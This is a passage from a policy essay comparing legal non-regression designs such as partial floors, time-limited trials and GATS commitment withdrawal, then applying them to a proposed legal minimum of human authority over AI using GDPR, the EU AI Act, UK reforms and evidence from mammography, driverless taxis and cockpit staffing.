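A list is quicker to apply than a general test, and a company can usually tell in advance whether it qualifies. But what a list covers depends on how courts read it. Under a separate EPA rule, officials can change a permit before it expires to correct "technical mistakes, such as errors in calculation", or mistaken interpretations of law. In a ruling reproduced by Justia, involving a Texas power agency that used this rule, a federal appeals court noted that the grounds for changing an existing permit were narrower than those for challenging a new one. A company that overlooks a mistake when it receives its permit may therefore find the mistake harder to correct later.

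The appliance efficiency law has no comparable list, although its standards also rest on forecasts. An exception for new information would let the energy department loosen a standard whose costs turned out much higher than expected, but not merely because the president wanted fewer regulations. It would not help voters who had changed their minds, since it would cover only mistakes about the facts.

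### Setting the floor a little lower

A partial floor protects most of the current level and allows the rest to be cut. The American spending rule for disadvantaged pupils, for example, sets the floor at 90 per cent of the previous year's level, compared with 100 per cent for special education.

The margin removes most of the penalty on pilots. If a $200,000 pilot raises a district's spending to $10.2 million, a rule requiring 90 per cent of the previous year's spending sets the next minimum at $9.18 million, so the district can drop the pilot and keep the money. It can also keep the savings when a contractor charges less than expected.

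The weakness of the yearly rule is that the minimum falls with spending. A district could cut 10 per cent every year and still comply, but after five years it would be spending only 59 per cent of the original amount. Lawmakers could slow the decline by setting the minimum at 90 per cent of the highest level in the previous five years. The district could then cut 10 per cent in the first year but would have to wait until the sixth for the next cut. After ten years it would still be spending 81 per cent of the original amount, compared with 35 per cent under the yearly rule. But using the highest level would again discourage large trials somewhat, because a large trial would raise the minimum for five years.

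The right margin depends on how much legitimate needs vary. Ten per cent is generous for a large city but may be too little for a village school, whose budget can change by more than that when one child with severe disabilities moves away. Exceptions for particular events, such as the existing one for falling enrolment, would suit the village school better than a wider margin for everyone.

### Letting one protection replace another

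A rule can also apply to the overall level of protection, so that a government may weaken one measure if it strengthens another enough to compensate. England's Environment Act lets ministers take into account a different kind of law that protects the environment equally well. California's traditional pension rule lets the state reduce a benefit if it gives employees a comparable new advantage. The UN committee considers social rights as a whole when it asks whether a cut is justified.

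This design is the most useful when circumstances change, because it lets a government move resources to where they do more good. But someone has to decide how much of one protection makes up for the loss of another. Mitchell and Munro find that non-regression clauses in treaties may not even specify how to identify and measure a single regression. A court that had to compare cleaner air with fewer wetlands would have still less guidance.

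A policy change may help some people at the expense of others. Suppose a government abolishes a heating subsidy worth €400 a year to each of 100,000 pensioners and gives the same amount to each of 100,000 young families. Total support is unchanged, but the pensioners are worse off. Warwick notes that the Inter-American Court, in a case about five Peruvian pensioners, thought it possible to find a violation of individuals' social rights while rejecting a claim about society in general. It is not yet clear whether the UN committee could take the same position.

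Lawmakers could answer this objection by capping how much any one group may lose, even if the total improves. In the example, the government might have to phase out the subsidy over several years or keep it for the poorest pensioners. The cap would block some exchanges that do more good than harm, but a government would find it harder to fund benefits for its supporters by cutting those of its opponents.

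### Trials that do not raise the floor

A government may hesitate to try a stricter standard or a more open market if it can't go back. The rule can remove this fear by letting the government adopt a measure for a fixed period and keeping the old reference level until the period ends. Since 2003, the French constitution has allowed laws and regulations to contain experimental provisions with a limited purpose and duration. The auditors similarly suggested that one-time spending on special education should not raise a district's minimum.

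The law should state that the end of a trial does not count as a step back. Otherwise, a court might compare the law on the day after expiry with the law on the day before and find a breach.

An expiry date also means that supporters of a trial need a majority to continue it. With an ordinary law, opponents need a majority to repeal it, and the people who benefit from a bad law only have to block them. Expiry therefore makes bad measures easier to remove but puts good ones at risk, since a busy or hostile parliament may let them lapse. In the two-period model, a trial of the doubtful measure (p = 0.4) is worthwhile if parliament would renew at least a fifth of successful trials. For the promising measure (p = 0.7), a trial is better than a ratcheted law only if parliament would renew at least about two-thirds of successful trials.

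A government could abuse an exception for trials by adopting each new environmental standard for three years at a time, so that it was never bound by any of them. A limit of one renewal would prevent this, because the government would have to make the standard permanent or drop it when the renewal expired. Lawmakers could also limit how much of the country a trial may cover, though this would rule out trials of measures that work only at full scale.

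Trials of weaker protection carry a different risk, because governments can extend them. The old protection should return automatically when a trial ends, as the UN committee's 2012 letter assumes. If a temporary cut lasts ten years, a child may go through most of school without the protection.

### Reviews with a date and a measure

A scheduled review requires someone to check whether a law is working. The energy department's regular reviews of appliance standards would correct more mistakes if the department could also loosen a standard based on its actual costs and savings.

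Reviews often come too late. The UN committee has only six hours to examine each country, and is supposed to do so every five years. Warwick found that the average gap between the last two examinations of OECD countries, which are mostly rich, was 9.7 years. Ireland began potentially retrogressive austerity measures in 2008, but the committee did not examine it until 2015. By then a different party led the government, so the committee was telling politicians to phase out measures that others had started. A temporary cut can also end before anyone examines it.

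The committee has seldom asked for the evidence it needs. Of the 207 lists of questions it had sent to governments before examinations, only three explicitly asked about potentially retrogressive measures. Greece and Portugal, which received two of the three, replied with general accounts of their economic situation. Showing that people are worse off in practice requires several years of data, which is expensive to collect, and a government may prefer not to collect figures that could embarrass it.

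Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by deciding what to measure and collecting the first data before the law takes effect. Introducing the law in some regions earlier than in others would provide a comparison. For example, if an appliance standard starts in a year when electricity prices jump, energy use may fall everywhere, and only a comparison can show how much of the fall the standard caused.

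The law must also state whether the protection continues or lapses if nobody carries out the review. Either choice gives the side it favours a reason to delay the review. It seems better for the protection to continue where a lapse would cause permanent damage, as with a species close to extinction. Letting a technical standard lapse would do less harm if a later government could easily restore it, although manufacturers would face more uncertainty.

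### Paying to withdraw a promise

Article XXI of the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) lets a member government change or withdraw a commitment once it has been in force for three years. The government must give at least three months' notice and negotiate compensation with any member whose trade might suffer. The usual compensation is a new commitment in another sector, which must benefit all WTO members, not only those that complained. If the talks fail, an affected member can ask for arbitration. A government that withdraws a commitment without providing the compensation the arbitrators call for may lose equivalent benefits in the other members' markets.

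This procedure does not require anyone to judge the government's reasons, so voters can change their minds without proving that the old policy was a mistake. A government that values a public monopoly at €50 million a year will give up concessions worth €30 million to get it, but one that values it at €20 million will not.

The United States used Article XXI after losing a WTO case to Antigua and Barbuda over online gambling. In 2007 it announced that it would withdraw gambling from its commitments, saying it had never meant to include it. It reached no agreement with Antigua, but it did with the EU, Japan and Canada, promising in return to keep several markets open, including warehousing and technical testing.

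Those markets were already largely open, so the United States gave up little by making the promise. Governments that promise less openness than they practise can bargain with the difference. A strict ratchet removes this difference, so a government bound by one would have to open a market it would rather keep closed to have something to offer. Small countries also have less to offer, and less power to retaliate when a large country withdraws.

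Buying out an environmental or social protection is harder to defend. A trading partner can accept a concession on warehousing in place of one on gambling, but a species that goes extinct cannot be compensated. If a government cuts disability benefits, compensating another state does not help the people who lose them. Paying those people might be fair, but it could cost as much as the benefits. The procedure therefore suits market access, where the losers are mostly firms whose losses can be estimated in money.

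### Choosing a design

Combining designs can close some of their loopholes. A government could be required to publish measured results before renewing a trial, and a partial floor could allow small changes while a justification test covers large ones. Lawmakers should still add conditions sparingly, because the UN committee kept adding them until it could hardly apply the test in the time it had.

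| Design | Cost it mainly reduces | Loophole it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Justification test | Lock-in of mistaken or outdated laws | Governments learn which reasons pass, or exploit vague criteria |
| Listed exceptions | Lock-in caused by factual or technical errors | Officials or companies stretch a category such as "new information" |
| Partial floor | Chill on pilots and penalties for efficiency | Small cuts add up if the floor follows spending down |
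| Judging the overall level | Blocked adaptation and outdated proxies | Doubtful gains excuse definite losses, often for different people |
| Time-limited trial | Chill on experiments | Governments keep renewing trials to avoid being bound |
| Scheduled review | Mistakes that nobody notices | Governments delay the review or avoid collecting the data |
| Buying out a commitment | Lost policy space | Governments pay with concessions that cost them little |

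## What would a floor under human authority over AI protect?

A floor under human authority would be a legal minimum of decision-making that a government or company may not transfer to AI systems. It would protect a form of power, whereas the ratchets discussed so far have protected things such as clean rivers, pensions and open markets. The main argument for such a floor starts from the worry that people could lose control of their institutions without anyone taking it from them.

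### Losing influence one sensible step at a time

A bank lets software approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes, a newspaper lets it write articles, and a ministry lets it draft regulations. Each step may be sensible, but together they could leave people with little influence over the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this process gradual disempowerment in *Position*.

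The argument depends on a claim about why institutions serve people. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later essay by one of the paper's co-authors, says they do so mostly because they need people. Suppose a government wants to stop paying benefits to its opponents' supporters. If it needs 20,000 caseworkers to carry out the order, many may refuse, leak it to the press or go on strike. If software handles the claims, the government may need only a few technicians. No law gave the caseworkers this leverage, so the government can remove it without repealing anything.

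People could also lose skills and the habit of taking part. Caseworkers who stop assessing claims get out of practice, and the office stops training new ones. Citizens who no longer help run an institution know less about what it does and find it harder to object. By the time they want their influence back, they may have nothing left to bargain with. In the two-period model, such a loss would count as large and permanent, like the extinction of a species, and would strengthen the case for a legal floor.

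### Would it be a mistake to keep control?

The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing over decisions could be very good for people if the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts in their interests. The essay argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so it could be "a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI". People would still own companies and could tax AI systems' earnings. Because the process would be gradual, they could also foresee problems and fix them with AI's help.

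According to the essay, a few people are much more likely to gain power over everyone else than aligned AI is to leave all humans powerless. The politicians and executives in charge would have truthful AI advisers and a strong interest in keeping their positions.

In reply, one co-author doubts that people with formal power will keep real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king now has little say in how it is used. A government's AI systems might similarly serve the state as an institution while officials approve whatever the systems propose. If the systems instead obeyed the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Income from property is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on the state enforcing property rights. People who lose their savings can live on wages only if someone needs their work.

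Another participant answered that Parliament's supporters executed one English king and overthrew another, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of influence. Jedlička (2026) makes a related objection to the whole theory in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that the theory includes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out strikes, political movements and other resistance that could slow or reverse it.

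Resistance would make a legal floor less necessary, because voters could stop harmful transfers as they happened. But strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so the resistance Jedlička expects may depend on the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. Fixing problems as they appear likewise depends on people still being able to take decisions back, which is a reason to protect that ability even if most transfers turn out well.

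A floor that also guards against concentrated power would need to require more than a human in charge, since a rule requiring only that would let one minister control a million automated decisions. To preserve the leverage of ordinary officials, the law would have to keep many of them involved.

### Four kinds of floor

Suppose a woman with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. The benefits office has software that can read her medical records, judge whether she can work and write the decision letter. A floor under human authority could restrict the software in four ways.

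A **task reservation** would require a caseworker to assess her claim. The software could book her appointment or translate her letters, but it could not judge how the injury affects her. A **human final decision** would let the software assess her claim and recommend an answer, which a caseworker would accept or reject. Under a **power to review, stop and take back**, the software could refuse her claim by itself, but she could ask a caseworker to reconsider, and the office could switch the software off and return to human decisions. A **minimum human share** would apply to the office as a whole. If people had to decide 20 per cent of claims, the software could decide hers without human review, as long as caseworkers decided enough of the others.

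These floors keep very different numbers of people at work. Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims a month and each caseworker can spend 130 hours a month on them. A full assessment takes two hours, and checking a recommendation takes 15 minutes. Five per cent of claimants ask for a review, which also takes two hours. The table shows how many caseworkers each floor would require.

| What the law fixes | What the software may do | What it may not do | Caseworkers needed |
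|---|---|---|---|
| Task reservation | Handle appointments and paperwork | Assess the claim | 154 |
| Human final decision | Assess the claim and recommend an answer | Grant or refuse the benefit | 19 |
| Power to review, stop and take back | Grant or refuse the benefit | Prevent people from overruling it or switching it off | 8 |
| Minimum human share of 20 per cent | Decide up to 8,000 claims a month | Decide the other 2,000 | 31 |

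In this invented example, a rule can protect claimants without protecting the office's ability to work without AI. The office needs only eight caseworkers to give every claimant a right to review by a person, but it would need 154 if it found a serious fault and switched the software off. The power to take decisions back from the software is therefore of little use unless the office also keeps trained staff, usable records and a plan for recruiting quickly.

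A human final decision can also lose its value even when the office complies with the rule requiring it. If caseworkers spent two minutes on each recommendation instead of 15, three of them could approve all 10,000. The claimant's letter would still have a human signature, but the caseworker who signed it would barely have considered her case.

A minimum share protects her less, because she may be one of the 8,000 people whose claims the software decides. It is better at preserving skills, since 31 people still assess whole claims and could train others. It also lets the office compare human and automated decisions. But the office could meet the minimum by giving caseworkers only the easiest claims, so the law would need to require random selection.

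### What existing laws protect

European data protection law comes closest to requiring a human to make the final decision. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation generally may not rely solely on automated processing for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes solely automated processing as having no meaningful human involvement.

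Article 22 makes a human decision the default, with three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Under the third, a benefits office could automate its decisions if parliament passed a law that allowed this and included suitable safeguards.

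In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the article harder to avoid. A German credit agency calculated scores that banks used to judge loan applicants. The court held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. The rule could therefore apply to the agency even if a bank employee formally refused the loan.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act protects the power to review and stop high-risk AI systems. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them, disregard or reverse their output, and halt them safely. They include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 14 does not generally require a person to make each decision, but when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

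Administrative lawyers in Spain and Italy discuss a "reserve of humanity", the idea that some official decisions should be left to people. In Spain the debate centres on discretion. A Catalan law of 2010 allows public bodies to automate only acts that they can program using objective criteria. An office might therefore automate calculating a pension from someone's age and contributions, but not judging whether an injured person can reasonably be expected to work.

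The Italian version began when some teachers sued over software that had assigned them to schools across the country. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that public bodies could use algorithms but required human involvement capable of checking, confirming or rejecting the result. Italy's 2025 AI law goes further for the courts by reserving for judges all decisions on interpreting the law, weighing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings.

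An Illinois law on psychotherapy from August 2025 reserves therapeutic conversations with clients for people. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself. It may draft a treatment plan only if a therapist reviews and approves it, so the law requires only that a human make the final decision on the plan.

These laws protect individuals from bad decisions, and any effect on the wider balance of power is a by-product. None of them sets a minimum human share for a whole institution, although that is the floor most directly aimed at gradual disempowerment.

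### Britain relaxes the rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* counts it among the changes that together make up the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

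Under the old rule, an employer could reject job applicants entirely by software only if it fit one of the exceptions. It may now do so with ordinary data if it informs the applicants and lets them respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The stricter rule now covers only decisions based wholly or partly on special category data, according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*. Such data includes information about health, ethnicity and religion.

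The reform probably matters less to the woman claiming disability benefit. Her claim involves health data, and the old rule already exempted automated decisions that another law authorised. British social security law has allowed computers to make benefit decisions since 1998.

If a standstill dated 2018, when the GDPR took effect, had protected human control over the final decision, it would have blocked the reform, at least for ordinary data. If it had protected only the power of review, it would probably have allowed the reform, because people can still ask for human intervention afterwards. And if the standstill had been an ordinary statute, Parliament could have repealed it in the Act that made the reform.

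Boys & Maughan's *ICO Updates Guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* reports that the reform's stated aims were to promote innovation and economic growth and make things easier for organisations while still protecting individuals. The safeguards support that last claim to some extent, since a rejected applicant can still reach a person and the employer does not have to pay someone to check thousands of decisions that nobody disputes.

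On the other side, Mondaq's *What you need to know about the Data Use and Access Act* expected privacy campaigners to see a lower standard of protection than under the GDPR. A right to review helps only people who know about it and have time to use it. Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use* doubts that the change was as necessary as its business supporters believed, because automated decisions were never illegal and required human oversight only in some circumstances.

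The new Article 22A treats a decision as fully automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for secondary legislation defining "meaningful". A minister could use such legislation to lower the protection by accepting a two-minute check as meaningful, so a standstill would have to protect the definition as well as the rule. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the draft is less strict on automated decisions that use no special category data.

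### The EU hesitates

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's data and AI laws. Supporters said it would save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). One change would have clarified that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

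Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, backed away from this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to have removed the changes to Article 22. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports changes on AI training, sensitive data and cookies, but none to Article 22. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Its members were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*), so the proposal could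 still return.

So far, ordinary politics has protected Article 22 without a standstill. Campaigners and data protection authorities criticised the package, and governments dropped several of its proposals. This supports Jedlička's view that people push back, though the British reform shows that they don't always succeed. Relying on ordinary politics also leaves the EU free to relax the article later if there are good reasons.

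The EU did postpone the AI Act's rules on human oversight. A separate omnibus on AI moved the start date for many high-risk systems, including those used for benefits, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. Companies that follow those standards can presume they comply with the act. Mills (2026) stresses in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the oversight duties themselves have not changed.

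Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem. The delay also means that people who claim benefits must wait another 16 months for the act's guarantee that officials can override the software, although Article 22 still applies in the meantime.

A standstill would have stopped the delay only if it protected the law as published. The oversight rules had not yet begun to apply, so a standstill that protected only duties already in force would not have covered them. The American ban on weakening appliance standards applies from publication. A similar rule for AI would have made companies comply in August 2026 without the technical standards meant to show them how.

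### Assembling a floor

Nobody seems to have published a complete non-regression rule for human authority over AI, but parts of one exist. A legislature could give people affected by an important automated decision the right to have a person reconsider it, as Article 22 of the GDPR often does. It could require that officials be able to override and stop the system, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does, and add a duty to keep enough trained staff to take the work back from the system. It could also keep a few tasks, such as judging criminal cases, reserved for people.

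A standstill would suit this floor better than a ratchet because an office could then use more human decision-makers than the law required without having to keep them forever. The legislature could also add a test for when going below the floor is justified, though a court as strict as Hungary's would probably not accept simpler administration as a reason.

The minimum human share of decisions would be the hardest part to write, because the law would have to define what counts as a decision. A caseworker who follows an AI system's summary of a medical file has formally decided the claim, but the summary may have determined the outcome if it left out the one scan that showed the injury.

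## Could such a floor block a beneficial transfer of tasks?

A legal minimum of human work can block a change that would leave people better off. Whether it does depends on what the law requires and how well people do the task compared with the machine. Existing or proposed rules require a certain number of humans in breast screening, taxis and airliners. Researchers have recently tested how much those humans add.

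### One radiologist instead of two

In many breast screening programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists must read every mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The second reader is there to catch cancers that the first misses. But *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries.

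The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of the work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists look for cancers. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

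Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The detection and workload figures come from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
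| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The researchers wanted to show that AI did not raise this rate by more than 20 per cent, and they succeeded. Their best estimate was a 12 per cent fall, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise, so the trial does not prove that AI lowered the rate.

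### What a frozen two-reader rule would have cost

Suppose a country screens 100,000 women a year and a standstill forbids it from using fewer than two radiologists per examination. On the Swedish figures, it would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening each year than with AI support. Its radiologists would also do about 88,000 more readings, which would take nearly 1,800 hours at 50 readings an hour.

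The trial did not measure how many deaths the earlier diagnosis of the 140 extra cancers prevented. The AI group had only about 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years if screening had missed them. Radiologists would have found some of them at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused any harm. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

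The saved time helps only if hospitals use it well. In remarks quoted by AJMC, Gommers suggested that radiologists could use it for other clinical work and so shorten patients' waits. A hospital that cut the posts instead would save money but wouldn't shorten waits.

A strict two-reader rule would also have prevented the trial, because most women in the AI group had only one reader. The researchers limited the risk by checking the results early. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, after the first 80,033 women, AI-supported reading was finding 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without AI, with the same rate of false alarms. A country with a two-reader rule would need an experiment clause to run a trial like Sweden's.

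### What the trial does not show

At least one radiologist read every examination in the Swedish trial, so the trial provides no evidence about AI reading alone. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing this. It found that AI alone detected 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, with a plausible range from 7% fewer to 4% more. One radiologist with AI detected 4% more than two radiologists.

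But radiologists read all of those examinations too. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a conference of radiologists discussed each examination to which the software gave a high enough score. The figure for AI alone is therefore an estimate of what the software would have contributed, not a result from a programme that sent women home on the software's reading alone. The European Society of Breast Imaging's *ESR Essentials* reports that AI generally caught more cancers than radiologists in reader studies, with slightly more false alarms, and that in ordinary screening it did about as well as they did.

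A law that reduced the required number of radiologists from two to one would therefore allow everything the trial supports. But it might block a beneficial transfer of tasks within a few years if a trial of AI alone went equally well.

### A driver in every car

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

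Waymo had to report every scrape, while people often don't report even serious crashes, so the researchers read the account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive reports for human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76 per cent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

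Waymo's own peer-reviewed research supports this. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which the cars did significantly worse than people. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a later study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compared Waymo's cars with people driving in the same places at the same times, to address the objection that taxis and private cars are on the road at different hours. According to Awan's *Waymo research* (2026), the cars had 359 fewer crashes with injuries across 127 million miles than human drivers would have had, and 53 per cent of that reduction came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

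Crashes of automated cars are less likely to injure someone than crashes of human-driven cars, partly because many automated cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, and that counting only cars with people inside removed about 42 per cent of the gap. This weakens claims about injuries more than it weakens the finding that Waymo's cars crash less often. Deaths are still too rare to compare. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles on American roads, so average drivers would have had about three deaths over the 220 million miles in Waymo's latest analysis.

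The results also apply only to Waymo. Other companies, including Zoox, don't publish enough about their mileage for anyone to calculate a crash rate. The evidence wouldn't support a law that opened driving to every automated system because of Waymo's record, or one that banned Waymo because of another company's crashes.

### Laws that would keep the driver

Several American legislatures have considered requiring a person in driverless cars. The Minneapolis city council passed an ordinance in 2026 that would have required a human monitor, but the mayor vetoed it. An attempt to override the veto failed 7–5, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) reports that supporters had cited safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft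 drivers. Boston city councillors proposed a similar rule in 2025, along with a study of the effect on drivers' jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.3669* would require a safety operator who can take over or shut the vehicle off.

A company that has to pay someone to sit in each car saves little by automating it, so it would probably not operate in the city, and passengers would keep riding with human drivers. Suppose a city's taxis cover 10 million miles a year and each driver covers 40,000. The rule would protect 250 jobs and, if the IIHS rates applied there, lead to about 28 more crashes a year. Taxi drivers may be better or worse than the average driver, so the true number of extra crashes could be quite different. The city could instead tax driverless rides and use the money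 to support drivers who lose work, which would protect their incomes without the extra crashes.

The safety case for a monitor is weaker than it looks. IIHS warns that supervising partly automated cars is monotonous, that people's attention drifts and that many trust the technology too much. The IIHS study cannot show whether Waymo's cars crash less with a monitor, because the company publishes mileage only for trips without one.

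An older legal floor has already been relaxed. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and Smith (2020) describes how lawyers came to disagree about what this meant for automated cars. In UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020), eight governments proposed that the requirement be "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle used an automated system that met national rules. The United Nations recorded the amendment's acceptance in January 2022, and it took effect that July.

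The change let each country decide whether to allow driverless cars on its own roads, whatever its neighbours do. An absolute ratchet on the driver requirement would have prevented the change. But the amendment also shows how governments can keep the wording of a human minimum while removing its substance, since the treaty still requires a driver but now allows that driver to be software.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

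For airliners, the evidence so far supports keeping the human minimum. European rules require two pilots on commercial jets and on commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as having both pilots at the controls.

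In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on earlier literature, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments, and found several problems that more automation does not yet solve. In one simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that the colleague in the next seat had fallen ill. Cameras and heart monitors are not yet as good at this, especially if the ill pilot is confused but still conscious. A pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically still act for 15 to 30 seconds, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on a mask in that time.

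A lone pilot also has nobody to check decisions. In one simulated emergency, the pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they went through the options together. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the solo periods would last up to two and a half hours and healthy pilots need a break slightly more often than that on average.

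Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, which is different from showing that flights would be less safe. One of the experiments had few participants, some tests found no difference in performance, and the manufacturers had not given details of the systems that would support a lone pilot. The rule survived because its critics had the burden of proof. Placing the burden on them seems right when an error could kill hundreds of people and the benefit is small. The researchers expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer, so Europe loses little by waiting.

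EASA has not ruled out a change. It wants manufacturers to develop cockpits that monitor pilots and reduce their workload, and to show that they work first on flights with two pilots. ScreenTrustCAD also tested its software alongside two radiologists. Testing this way is slower than replacing someone at once, but a failure during the test harms nobody if the second person catches it.

The four kinds of floor treat the three tasks quite differently.

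| Floor | Breast screening | Taxis | Airliners at cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reservation, at today's number of people | Blocks the Swedish method | Blocks driverless taxis | Keeps both pilots on duty |
| Human final decision | Allows the Swedish method, blocks AI reading alone | Unworkable, because braking can't wait for approval | Met by one pilot |
| Power to review, stop and take back | Allows both | Allows driverless taxis that the city can suspend | Met by one pilot |
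| Minimum human share | Allows AI alone for some women | Allows driverless taxis up to a limit | Allows one pilot on some flights |

A floor designed to preserve human authority in the cockpit would require only one pilot. The second pilot is there in case the first falls ill or makes a mistake. Such a floor is therefore a poor substitute for a safety rule, and a legislature may need both.

### Does a required human help?

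*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

The effect of combining people and AI depended largely on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment, people correctly spotted 55 per cent of fake hotel reviews, AI spotted 73 per cent and the two together spotted 69 per cent. People wrongly overruled the AI more often than they corrected it. But when people were better than the AI at a task, working with it tended to improve their results further. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions, and most human-authority rules cover decisions.

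Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI has improved a great deal since then, so a required human may now lower the quality of the result in more tasks. Newer evidence from screening shows that AI helps radiologists, which fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that AI usually helps people. Besides the Swedish trial, a South Korean study found that radiologists who read alone detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI's help and 5.01 without it. But both studies compared the combination only with people, so they did not test whether adding a person improves on AI alone.

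ScreenTrustCAD's figures of 1.04 for a radiologist with AI and 0.98 for AI alone suggest that the radiologist adds something, but the ranges overlap, so the true benefit could be several per cent or nothing. The Swedish trial concentrated the second reading by radiologists on examinations that the software rated as risky. A law that only required a human somewhere in the process would not ensure that anyone organised the work so sensibly.

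### Is there a right to a human decision?

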